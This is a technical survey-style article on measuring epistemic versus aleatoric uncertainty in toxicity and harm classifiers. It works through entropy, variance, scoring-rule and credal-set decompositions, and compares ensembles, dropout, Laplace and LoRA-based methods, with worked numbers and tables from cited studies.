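# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in learned harm classifiers

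## Harm classifiers and the two kinds of uncertainty

A harm classifier is a model trained on human judgments to estimate how likely a text is to count as harmful, for example as toxic, hateful or a personal attack. News sites and social platforms use these models to hide comments, warn the people writing them, and choose what human moderators should read first. When the estimate is near 50%, the number alone doesn't show why. The training data may have contained too few texts of that kind, or it may have contained plenty that people labelled differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Aleatoric uncertainty, named after the Latin word for dice, would remain even if the model had learned exactly how people label such texts. Several families of methods are meant to measure the two separately.

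### From votes to a probability

Most of what people write online is harmless, so a random sample gives a harm classifier few harmful examples to learn from. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built a classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. A majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9% of their random sample of 37,611 comments, so they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for such attacks. A majority saw an attack in 16.9% of these. At least ten crowd workers judged every comment, and each worker first had to get 70% right on a test. Their agreement was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

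Ten votes then have to become one training label. The traditional choice is the majority label, which is "attack" whether seven or all ten raters voted that way. A soft label keeps the share of raters who did, such as 0.7. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty, usually the cross-entropy. For a soft label s and a predicted probability p, this is −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals s. Training on soft labels therefore moves the prediction towards the share of raters who would flag the text, while training on majority labels moves it towards the probability that most raters would. If 60% of a large population would flag a comment, the ideal output is 0.6 under soft labels and close to 1 under majority labels from large panels.

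Soft labels also worked better in practice. With Wulczyn and colleagues' best model, they raised the rank correlation between the scores and the share of raters from 0.59 to 0.68. This is unsurprising, since majority labels don't record the share. But the AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless comment, also rose slightly, from 0.959 to 0.966, even though the test used majority labels to define attacks.

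A larger public dataset, Civil Comments, has the same structure. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the comments come from a plug-in that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then hired crowd raters to judge them. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) defined toxicity as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" that would make a person want to leave the conversation, and offered raters four answers: very toxic, toxic, hard to say, and not toxic. Of the 1.8 million comments, 8% were rated toxic. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, almost 9,000 people took part, and three to ten of them saw a typical comment.

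Each comment has a toxicity value, the share of its raters who called it toxic. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) gives the examples of "Who would read a book by a woman", with a value of 0.83, and "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?", with a value of 0.0. Many studies convert this value to a yes-or-no label using a threshold of 0.5. Even before this conversion, the value is imprecise when a comment has few raters. If half the population would call a comment toxic, four random raters will be unanimous one time in eight.

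### Two comments with the same score

Suppose that a classifier trained on Civil Comments gives a score of 0.5 to each of two new comments.

Comment A contains a coded insult that looks innocent to outsiders and appears nowhere in the training data. Every rater who knows the term would flag the comment.

Comment B is a sarcastic jab in ordinary words. The training data contain many similar remarks, and raters who fully understand B and the conversation around it split evenly over whether it is toxic.

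*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) includes several real examples from Civil Comments that come close to B. One is "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic.

The score of 0.5 is correct for B, because it matches how raters vote, but badly wrong for A, at least if the raters who matter are those who know the term. To improve the score for A, the platform can collect more comments with the coded insult, have informed raters label them, and retrain the model. Until then, it can send such comments to a moderator who knows the phrase. More votes on sarcastic jabs like B would only confirm that people disagree, so the platform instead needs a policy on whether to remove remarks that half its readers find toxic. Yadav similarly writes that a share near 0.5 represents "a contested value split", not a 50% chance that an action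 is objectively wrong.

The example is a favorable case, because an unfamiliar text won't necessarily score 0.5. Neural networks often give confident scores to inputs they get wrong, and since most comments are harmless, comment A might well have scored 0.05. Someone who saw only that score would not have suspected a gap in the data.

Better calibration of the score would not make it possible to tell comment A from comment B, because the obstacle is mathematical. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show this with a coin in their survey of the field, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. One person knows that the coin is fair and gives heads a probability of 1/2. Another knows nothing about the coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Averaging over those biases also gives 1/2, so the probability does not reflect the difference in what the two people know.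 Comment B is like a coin that someone has tested, and comment A is like an untested one. Anything computed from the score alone, such as its distance from 0.5, is the same for both.

### What the terms mean

To separate the two cases, we need to describe how uncertain the predicted probability itself is. A second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible label probabilities, represents this uncertainty. The simplest way to get one is to train several models for the same task and collect their predictions. The invented numbers below show the pattern that these methods are designed to detect.

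| | Predictions of five models | Average | Share of informed raters who would flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Comment B | 0.47, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Researchers usually measure the uncertainty of a single distribution by its entropy, which describes how spread out it is. For two classes, with probability p for "toxic", the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when p is 0 or 1, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and at its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both comments, so each has a total uncertainty of 1.

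Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of labels for the given text. All of the uncertainty about B is aleatoric, because a person who knew that raters split evenly still could not predict the next rater's choice. A has no aleatoric uncertainty, because the next informed rater will certainly flag it. Epistemic uncertainty is the part due to the model's limited information about the label distribution, and it shows up as spread among the five predictions. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) describes aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty about what a random draw from a distribution will be, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which distribution is the relevant one.

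These definitions refer to true values, but a classifier gives only estimates. The true aleatoric uncertainty of A is zero, but three of the five models in the table give A a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, so a method that relies on them will report substantial aleatoric uncertainty as well as epistemic uncertainty. When a model has epistemic uncertainty about a text, its estimate of how much raters would disagree about that text is also uncertain. The resulting error depends partly on the formula used to split total uncertainty into the two kinds, and partly on how well the set of predictions represents the epistemic uncertainty.

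### Where the distinction comes from

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to an old dispute over whether a probability is the stable frequency of an event or a degree of belief. Risk analysts later used both meanings together. For example, National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes separating the two kinds of uncertainty as fundamental to the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee's method for assessing earthquake hazards.

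Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, interpreted the distinction pragmatically for engineers. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. They also noted that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another. Likewise, a classifier that mislabels a coded insult in one comment is likely to mislabel it in a thousand. By contrast, over a thousand sarcastic jabs like B, the overall share of votes is predictable even though the individual votes are not.

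The distinction reached deep learning largely through computer vision. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, studied networks that label each pixel of a street scene or estimate its distance from the camera. They described aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about the model, which enough data would remove. They argued that modeling aleatoric uncertainty is most effective with very large datasets, because the data have already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. But aleatoric uncertainty alone could not identify inputs unlike the training data, such as comment A. Their description of aleatoric uncertainty also fits comment B less well than it fits sensor noise. The distance a sensor measures has a true value, but raters who disagree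 about sarcasm may not be making errors, and Wulczyn and colleagues had already remarked that personal attacks arguably have no single true class.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman then defined the two concepts for machine learning in general, and repeated Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's warning that they are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". In their example, two classes overlap when the model uses one feature of each item but separate cleanly when it also uses a second. With one feature, the overlap counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Adding the second removes the overlap but increases epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn and needs more data.

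Harm datasets lack many features that could help explain why raters disagree. Civil Comments raters did not see the comment that a remark replied to, and some of their disagreements might disappear if they had. The rater's identity can serve as another feature. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes 25,500 Civil Comments items that three groups rated again: LGBTQ raters, African American raters and a control group from the general US population, with up to five people from each group per comment. If one group flags a comment and another does not, the disagreement appears random when a model receives only the text, but becomes predictable when the model also receives the rater's group.

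The "true distribution of labels" is therefore always the distribution for some rater pool, the population that supplies the raters. Changing the pool can change the distribution a good deal. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that only 50% of its participants agreed when Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, rated content 90% likely to be toxic.

Even with the pool and the inputs fixed, researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes a case that fits comment A, in which training has left only two possibilities, that everyone flags the text or that no one does. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that remain plausible. Most methods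 applied to harm classifiers measure disagreement, and under that definition A has high epistemic uncertainty, as it should.

A moderator or researcher would like to infer from a high epistemic estimate that there were too few training examples of the relevant kind to fix the prediction, and from a high aleatoric estimate that harm is a vague concept, but it is unclear whether either inference holds. A vague concept has borderline cases that its definition does not settle even for someone who knows all the facts. The definition of toxicity that Borkan and colleagues used leaves room for such cases, since it doesn't specify how unreasonable a remark must be or who has to want to leave. But raters also split when they misread a text or lack its context, and five models trained on the same data may all agree that comment A is harmless if none of that data contained the coded insult.

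## Splitting the entropy of a prediction

The usual way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is to average several predictions for the same text and split the entropy of that average into two parts. This works with any method that produces a second-order distribution. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) calls it the most widely used decomposition. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) credits it to a 2018 paper by Depeweg and colleagues.

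### The derivation

Suppose M models estimate the probability that a comment will be called toxic as θ₁, …, θ_M, with average θ̄. The entropy of a probability p is h(p), now calculated with natural logarithms, so it is measured in nats and its maximum is 0.693 instead of 1.

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, h(θ̄). Now imagine learning that model m has the true distribution of labels. The uncertainty left about the next rater's vote would be h(θ_m), and all of it would be aleatoric. Nobody knows which model is right, so the formula takes the mean over all of them:

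aleatoric = (1/M) Σ h(θ_m)

Epistemic uncertainty is whatever remains:

epistemic = h(θ̄) − (1/M) Σ h(θ_m)

This difference can't be negative, because the entropy curve is a dome, and the average height of several points on a dome is never more than the height above their average position. Writing out the logarithms turns the difference into

(1/M) Σ [θ_m ln(θ_m/θ̄) + (1 − θ_m) ln((1 − θ_m)/(1 − θ̄))]

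Each bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one model's prediction from the average prediction, which measures how much the two differ and is zero only when they are equal. On this definition, epistemic uncertainty is therefore how much the models' predictions differ, on average, from their mean.

We can calculate this split for the two comments from the previous section, using slightly simpler predictions. For comment B, the sarcastic jab, suppose all five models predict 0.5. The average is 0.5 and each model's entropy is 0.693, so total and aleatoric uncertainty are both 0.693 and epistemic uncertainty is 0. For comment A, the coded insult, suppose the models predict 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95. The average is again 0.5, so the total is again 0.693. But h(0.05) and h(0.95) are each only 0.1985, so the aleatoric part is (4 × 0.1985 + 0.693)/5, or about 0.297, and the epistemic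 part is about 0.396.

The epistemic part is also the mutual information between the label and the model, which is how much one reveals about the other. If we pick one of the five models for A at random, each has a probability of 0.2, and the entropy of the choice is ln 5, or 1.609 nats. The picked model then generates a vote. If the vote is "toxic", Bayes' rule changes the five probabilities to 0.02, 0.02, 0.2, 0.38 and 0.38, with an entropy of 1.214. A "not toxic" vote gives the same probabilities in reverse order. Either way, the vote removes 0.396 nats of uncertainty about the model, which matches the epistemic part calculated earlier. For B, a vote would leave all five probabilities at 0.2. This difference first made mutual information attractive for choosing which examples to label, the purpose for which Houlsby and colleagues proposed it in 2011.

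The formula ranks the two comments correctly, but it gives A an aleatoric part of 0.297 when the true value is zero. The error would be larger with the more gradual predictions in the previous section's table, which would give an aleatoric part of 0.418 and an epistemic part of only 0.275.

### Wimmer and colleagues' objections

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but argue that these quantities do not measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The entropy split lacks two of the properties they think such measures should have. Epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance, and it should stay the same when a set of predictions shifts along the scale without becoming more or less spread out.

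Complete ignorance is conventionally represented as a uniform distribution over all probabilities from 0 to 1. The average probability is 0.5, so total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The mean entropy is the area under the binary entropy curve, which is exactly 0.5 nats. The formula therefore assigns 0.5 nats to aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.193 to epistemic uncertainty. This attributes most of the uncertainty to noise in the labels, even though the learner has seen no data.

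The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 0.693 when half of the models give 0 and the other half give 1. Someone with these predictions already knows that the raters will all agree, and a single vote would show which label they choose. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) gives an interpretation under which 0.193 is correct. It treats total uncertainty as the loss a learner should expect from its best prediction, and epistemic uncertainty as the part of that loss it would avoid if it knew the true distribution. Under a uniform belief, most of the possible shares of toxic votes would leave the next vote hard to predict, so knowing the share would reduce the loss by only 0.193 nats on average. The number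 is therefore correct for predicting votes, but misleading for a moderator who wants to know whether the training data covered a phrase.

The uniform distribution is also a questionable way to represent ignorance. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that it looks the same as precise knowledge that all the possibilities are equally likely. It also depends on the scale, because a belief that is uniform over probabilities is not uniform over log-odds, even though someone who knows nothing about a probability also knows nothing about its log-odds. Part of the problem with the 0.193 may therefore come from the representation rather than the formula.

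The objection that sliding predictions along the scale changes their epistemic uncertainty matters mainly near the ends of the scale. In the middle the change is trivial: a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.027 nats, and one from 0.45 to 0.85 has 0.030. But three models that give 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54 produce an epistemic uncertainty of 0.002, while three that give 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 produce 0.013, six times as much for the same spread. Most comments are harmless and get low scores, so this affects much of a harm classifier's output. The higher uncertainty there may even be desirable, since a score of 0.09 means a rater is nine times as likely to object as a score of 0.01 does.

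Wimmer and colleagues' last objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty shared a maximum of 0.693 and both reached it under complete ignorance. Subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty would then leave zero for aleatoric uncertainty, even for a text like B on which raters disagree. The remainder could at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, rising towards it as data accumulated. The entropy split doesn't provide even a lower bound, because its aleatoric part is an average over the learner's current beliefs and can be too high or too low.

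Their experiments with image classifiers show the same problem. They trained the classifiers on samples ranging from 1% to 100% of the available images. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, even though the noise in the images didn't depend on the sample size, so part of the estimate had reflected a lack of data.

### Variance instead of entropy

Several of the proposed repairs keep the second-order distribution and change the measure of spread. Code a vote as 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. Its variance is θ̄(1 − θ̄), and the law of total variance divides this into two parts:

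θ̄(1 − θ̄) = (1/M) Σ θ_m(1 − θ_m) + (1/M) Σ (θ_m − θ̄)²

The first sum is the aleatoric part, the average variance of a vote if one of the models is right. The second is the epistemic part, the variance of the models' predictions. For B the total is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. For A the aleatoric part is (4 × 0.0475 + 0.25)/5 = 0.088, and the epistemic part is 4 × 0.45²/5 = 0.162. The epistemic part is 65% of A's total, compared with 57% under entropy.

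Variance is defined for numbers, but a classifier that chooses among "hateful", "offensive" and "neither" outputs categories. Sale and colleagues therefore treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question, compute the two parts for each, and add them up if a single figure is needed. With two categories, this doubles every number above but does not change the shares. The separate figures can be more useful than the sum. They might show, for instance, that the models all classify a comment as at least offensive and differ only on whether it is hateful.

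This version fixes the sliding problem, because moving all the predictions by the same amount doesn't change their variance. The problem of ignorance remains, because for a uniform distribution the aleatoric part is 1/6 and the epistemic part is 1/12, so two thirds of the uncertainty still counts as aleatoric. Grünefeld and colleagues write that the variance split avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found, but the theorem in Sale and colleagues' paper shows only that total uncertainty is greatest under a uniform distribution.

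The two formulas often rank inputs similarly. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and tested whether the epistemic score was higher for handwritten digits, which the networks had never seen. The AUROC was 0.895 with mutual information and 0.882 with variance. For networks trained on everyday objects and tested on house numbers, the AUROCs were 0.760 and 0.761, respectively.

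In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) prove that the entropy and variance splits are the same identity under different losses, and that mutual information is approximately the variance of the predictions divided by 2θ̄(1 − θ̄). This denominator shrinks near 0 and 1, which explains the sixfold difference between the two sets of three models. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) deliberately uses a similar measure, dividing each category's variance by its mean probability. Alamri and colleagues also show that only a quadratic loss leaves disagreement unchanged under every such shift. Requiring that property therefore means choosing squared error as the loss, which a platform that cares about the difference between 1% and 9% may not want to do.

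### Choosing the loss

Hofman and colleagues generalize this connection to any proper scoring rule, which is a loss that a forecaster minimizes, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. The expected loss of a prediction is the loss that would remain if the predicted probabilities were correct, plus the excess caused by their being wrong. Averaging these two terms over the second-order distribution gives the aleatoric and epistemic parts, respectively. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy split, and squared error gives the variance split.

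Zero-one loss, which counts only whether the predicted label is wrong, can give zero epistemic uncertainty even when models disagree. Suppose five models give a comment toxicity probabilities of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The epistemic part is 0.059 under entropy, because the models differ, but zero under zero-one loss, because every model puts the comment above 0.5 and knowing which is right wouldn't change the label. Zero-one loss is the relevant measure for a platform that removes comments at that threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the same predictions fall on both sides of it, so the decision is uncertain, and the loss has to weight wrongly removing a comment and wrongly keeping one differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning: One Size Does Not Fit All* (2025) develops the same family of measures and ties the choice among them to the task.

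Hofman and colleagues also change what each model is compared with. The standard formula uses the average prediction, but a learner whose uncertainty is described by its second-order distribution might not predict the average. They instead have the learner predict with a randomly chosen model and score that prediction against a second model, also chosen at random. With the logarithmic loss, the epistemic part for A rises from 0.396 to 1.060, while the aleatoric part stays at 0.297. Under complete ignorance, the two parts are equal, at 0.5 each. Total uncertainty now depends on the spread of the predictions as well as their average, which addresses another of Wimmer and colleagues' complaints. However, the measure has no upper limit, and it is infinite if one model gives 0 and another gives 1.

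### Intervals of probabilities

A more radical fix replaces the second-order distribution with a credal set, which is a set of possible probability distributions with no weights for how likely each one is. For a two-way classifier, it is an interval of probabilities. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) builds a credal set from an ordinary ensemble by taking the lowest and highest prediction for each class. *probly* (2026) describes the usual way to measure the set's uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between them.

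For B, the interval is the single point 0.5, so the gap is zero. For A, it runs from 0.05 to 0.95, so the highest entropy is 0.693, the lowest is 0.199 and the gap is 0.495. Complete ignorance corresponds to the whole interval from 0 to 1, where the highest entropy is 0.693 and the lowest is 0. All the uncertainty is then epistemic, as Wimmer and colleagues wanted, and knowing nothing no longer gives the same result as knowing that every share is equally common.

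The table compares the formulas. Each cell has the aleatoric part, the epistemic part and, in brackets, the epistemic share of the total. The units differ between rows, so only the shares can be compared across rows. B's uncertainty is entirely aleatoric under every formula.

| Formula | Comment A | Complete ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.297, 0.396 (57%) | 0.500, 0.193 (28%) |
| Variance | 0.088, 0.162 (65%) | 0.167, 0.083 (33%) |
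| Zero-one loss | 0.140, 0.360 (72%) | 0.250, 0.250 (50%) |
| Logarithmic loss, random pairs | 0.297, 1.060 (78%) | 0.500, 0.500 (50%) |
| Lowest and highest entropy | 0.199, 0.495 (71%) | 0, 0.693 (100%) |

One weakness of intervals is that they ignore how many models give each value, so a single outlier can set the result. If four models give 0.5 and one gives 0.95, the gap is 0.495, the same as for A, but the epistemic part from the entropy split is only 0.083. The gap can also miss large differences in width. The interval from 0.5 to 0.95 is half as wide as A's, but has the same highest and lowest entropies. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, object that the gap is merely the remainder of a subtraction and has no clear meaning of its own.

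They measure distances instead. Epistemic uncertainty is half the greatest distance between any two distributions in the set. For two classes this can be half the width of the interval, which gives 0.45 for A and 0.225 for the narrower interval. Width is a sensible measure for two classes, but volume, its analogue for more classes, works less well, as Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023) showed in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* Aleatoric uncertainty becomes a range, because each distribution in the set implies a different amount of it. Measured as the distance from the probability to the nearer of 0 and 1, it lies between 0.05 and 0.5 for A. The range shows uncertainty about this value that a single number would leave out, but it still excludes A's true value of zero.

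### The limits of any formula

The true value is outside because none of the five models gave A a probability of 1, and a different formula wouldn't change that. Every measure in this section is calculated from the models' predictions, so it can only divide up the uncertainty they contain.

Suppose that all five models had missed the coded insult and given A a probability of 0.05. The entropy split would give 0.199 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The variance split would also put the epistemic part at zero, and the interval would shrink to a point. Every measure would show less epistemic uncertainty than before, even though the models would be more wrong. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) acknowledges that the measures it proposes also give a more confident learner a lower epistemic score, even if the learner's predictions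 are badly miscalibrated.

Alamri and colleagues call the missing quantity grounding. It is the distance between the average prediction and the true distribution, and their decomposition includes it as a third term alongside disagreement and average entropy. With squared error, A's original predictions have a grounding term of (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and a disagreement of 0.162. When all the models give 0.05, the grounding term rises to 0.90 and the disagreement falls to zero. But computing the grounding term requires the true share of raters who would flag the comment, which is what the classifier was supposed to estimate.

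The formulas also don't refer to training data, so more data may not reduce a high epistemic figure, and a high aleatoric figure may still be reducible. In an experiment on artificial data with known probabilities, Alamri and colleagues found that networks with only one or two hidden units remained more uncertain than they should have been, even with 20,000 examples. Anyone who saw that more data made no difference would have called the excess uncertainty aleatoric, but wider networks removed it.

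How a method builds the second-order distribution can matter more than the formula applied to it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) studies classifiers that compare a new item with every training example, using several models for each comparison. The same raw output yields three different second-order distributions, and so three different uncertainty measurements, depending on whether the predictions are averaged over the examples, averaged over the models, or kept separate.

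Wimmer and colleagues saw a similar effect with the entropy split itself. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes increasingly close to square, which should raise mainly aleatoric uncertainty. An ensemble of ten separately trained networks showed roughly this pattern. With a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and samples variations of its parameters from a bell-shaped distribution, most of the increase appeared as epistemic uncertainty. On random polygons, which neither method had seen in training, almost only the epistemic part rose with the Laplace approximation, as it should, while both parts rose with the ensemble.

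## Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

The formulas in the previous section need several predictions for the same text. In theory, these come from applying Bayes' rule to a network's weights. The rule starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible settings of the weights before training, and shifts probability towards the settings that explain the training labels well. The result is the posterior, and each setting in it gives its own prediction. When few training examples are relevant to a text, settings that give different predictions for it remain plausible. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers use approximations, which differ in how much their predictions vary.

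### Four ways to vary a network

A toy classifier illustrates the differences. It has one weight for each phrase, adds up the weights of the phrases in a comment, and converts the total to a probability, with a total of 0 giving 0.5. Suppose the weights of a comment's ordinary phrases add up to 0, and the comment also contains a coded insult that never occurred in training.

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the same network, trained from different random starting weights and usually with the examples in different orders. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed it as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. In the toy classifier, the training data never changes the insult's weight, so each copy keeps its own random starting value and the copies disagree. How much they disagree depends on how large the designer made the starting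 values. Five copies require five training runs, and five passes for every comment.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on, ran each input through the network several times, and showed that the varying outputs approximate Bayesian inference. In the toy classifier, however, if each phrase drops out with probability r, the variance of the total is r/(1 − r) times the sum of the squared weights, a formula that does not include the number of training examples. If the coded insult's weight is near zero, dropping it changes almost nothing, so the spread is small even though the data provide no information about that phrase. Deeper networks behave less simply, but their spread also depends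 on a dropout rate that someone chose.

The Laplace approximation also trains one network, but then measures the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply it rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A sharp rise means the data fix a weight precisely. The approximation is a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, with a variance equal to the inverse of the curvature. Suppose the prior in the toy classifier gives the insult's weight a standard deviation of 2, which contributes 1/2² = 0.25 to the curvature. Each training comment that contains the insult and has a predicted probability of p adds p(1 − p), or 0.25 if p is 0.5. With no such comments, the standard deviation stays at 2, and one standard deviation either side of the total covers probabilities from 0.12 to 0.88. With 99 of them, the curvature is 25, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the range is 0.45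 to 0.55. The wide range roughly matches comment A, the coded insult from the first section, and the narrow range roughly matches comment B, the sarcastic jab.

Weight sampling skips the bell shape and tries to draw from the posterior itself. A common version adds noise to ordinary training:

θ_new = θ − α∇U(θ) + √(2α) ε

Here θ is the set of weights, α the step size, U the negative logarithm of the posterior, and ε noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. The gradient pulls the weights towards a better fit to the data, while the noise keeps them moving. In the long run, and with small steps, they visit each region about in proportion to its posterior probability, so weights saved along the way serve as a set of models. The insult's weight would vary over the whole range the prior allows. In practice, a run can get stuck in one region. Cyclical sampling periodically raises the step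 size to move the weights elsewhere, then lowers it before saving any.

### Classifiers built on large language models

Most platforms cannot repeat the full training of a large language model. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) note in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that even keeping five such models in memory is impossible in many settings. Their ensemble members differ only in their low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to a frozen model. Each adapter changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536. Several adapters can therefore share one base model. The researchers found that these ensembles improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

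Members differ more when they are also trained on different data. *POETS* (2026), which trains ensembles of adapters to optimize a language model's outputs, gives each member its own random reweighting of the examples. Reducing this reweighting made the members more alike, while raising the adapter rank from 16 to 256 made them less alike. Reweighting is appealing when data is thin, because a prediction that rests on three training comments will change when one drops out of the sample. It can't help with phrases that are absent from the training data.

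The Laplace approximation also works with adapters. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) counts roughly 6 million trainable weights in rank-8 adapters for a model with 7 billion weights. A full curvature matrix would have an entry for every pair of trainable weights, about 36 trillion in total, so the method uses a more compact approximation. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) explains that the method then treats the network as linear near its trained weights, which turns the uncertainty about the weights into a Gaussian distribution over the output scores. Sampling from that distribution gives the set of predictions.

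Another option is to keep the model fixed and vary the prompt. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) contrasts its own method with that of Hou and colleagues, who took this approach. In harm classification, disagreement between prompts may come from a vague definition of harm, a source of uncertainty that an epistemic estimate is supposed to exclude. For example, "Is this comment toxic?" and "Would this comment make someone leave the discussion?" are different questions, and a model can answer them differently without lacking any data.

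Finally, a platform can compare answers from several existing models. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. They measured aleatoric uncertainty as the average dissimilarity among one model's repeated answers, and epistemic uncertainty as the extra dissimilarity between its answers and the other models'. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones had higher epistemic scores than the right ones. Comparing models therefore helped identify confident mistakes that repeated sampling had missed. However, the epistemic score was most informative on tasks with a unique correct answer, so it may be less informative for questions without one, such as whether a sarcastic comment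 is toxic.

| Method | What makes the predictions differ | Training | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, order of the data | One full run per member | One pass per member |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off at random | One run | One pass per prediction |
| Laplace | Draws around one trained solution | One run plus a curvature estimate | One pass plus gradients |
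| Weight sampling | Noise during training | One long run | One pass per saved set of weights |
| Adapter ensemble | Starting weights of the adapters | One short run per adapter | One pass per adapter |
| Varied prompts | Wording of the question | None | One pass per prompt |
| Varied models | Data, training and architecture | None, if the models exist | One pass per model |

### Do the estimates track disagreement among raters?

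Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested two of these methods on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They used 4,999 film review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, 23,990 Reddit comments from GoEmotions with nine emotion labels, and a balanced set of 4,674 hateful and non-hateful posts from the Gab Hate Corpus. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on each dataset's majority labels, then correlated the entropy of the averaged prediction with the entropy of the raters' votes on each text. They did not split the predictive entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts, so their results apply only to total uncertainty.

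The table gives the average correlation for each dataset. Its last column gives the error rate, averaged over the datasets, when Alies and colleagues used the scores to classify texts as ambiguous or unambiguous. Label smoothing refers to a single model trained with slightly softened majority labels.

| Method | Emotion | Sentiment | Hate speech | Sorting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 43.6% |
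| Label smoothing | 0.155 | 0.135 | 0.046 | 46.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.216 | 0.167 | 0.084 | 43.1% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.073 | 41.2% |
| Single model, soft labels | 0.375 | 0.290 | 0.375 | 37.4% |

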